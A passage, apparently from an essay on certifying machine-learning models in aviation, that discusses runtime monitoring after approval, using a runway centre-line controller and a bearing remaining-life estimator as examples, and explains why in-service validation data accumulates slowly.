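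The third reply is to keep checking after approval. He and Schumann combine analysis before deployment with a runtime monitor for a network that keeps an unmanned aircraft on the centre line of a runway. Agogino and colleagues suggest collecting data while the model is in use and reassessing its performance with that data. On a runway, it soon becomes clear whether the aircraft is off the line, but a model that estimates a bearing's remaining life is much harder to check. If staff replace a bearing because its estimated remaining life is 20 hours, nobody finds out whether it would have lasted 20 hours or 200. To find out, the manufacturer would have to run some of the removed bearings to failure on a test rig.

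Experience in service also accumulates slowly. An airline that replaces 200 bearings a year would need about 15 years to collect 2,995 cases, and by then the bearings, the sensors and the network may all have changed. Until then, inspections on fixed dates can limit the harm from causes nobody listed, but they use up some of the estimator's savings.
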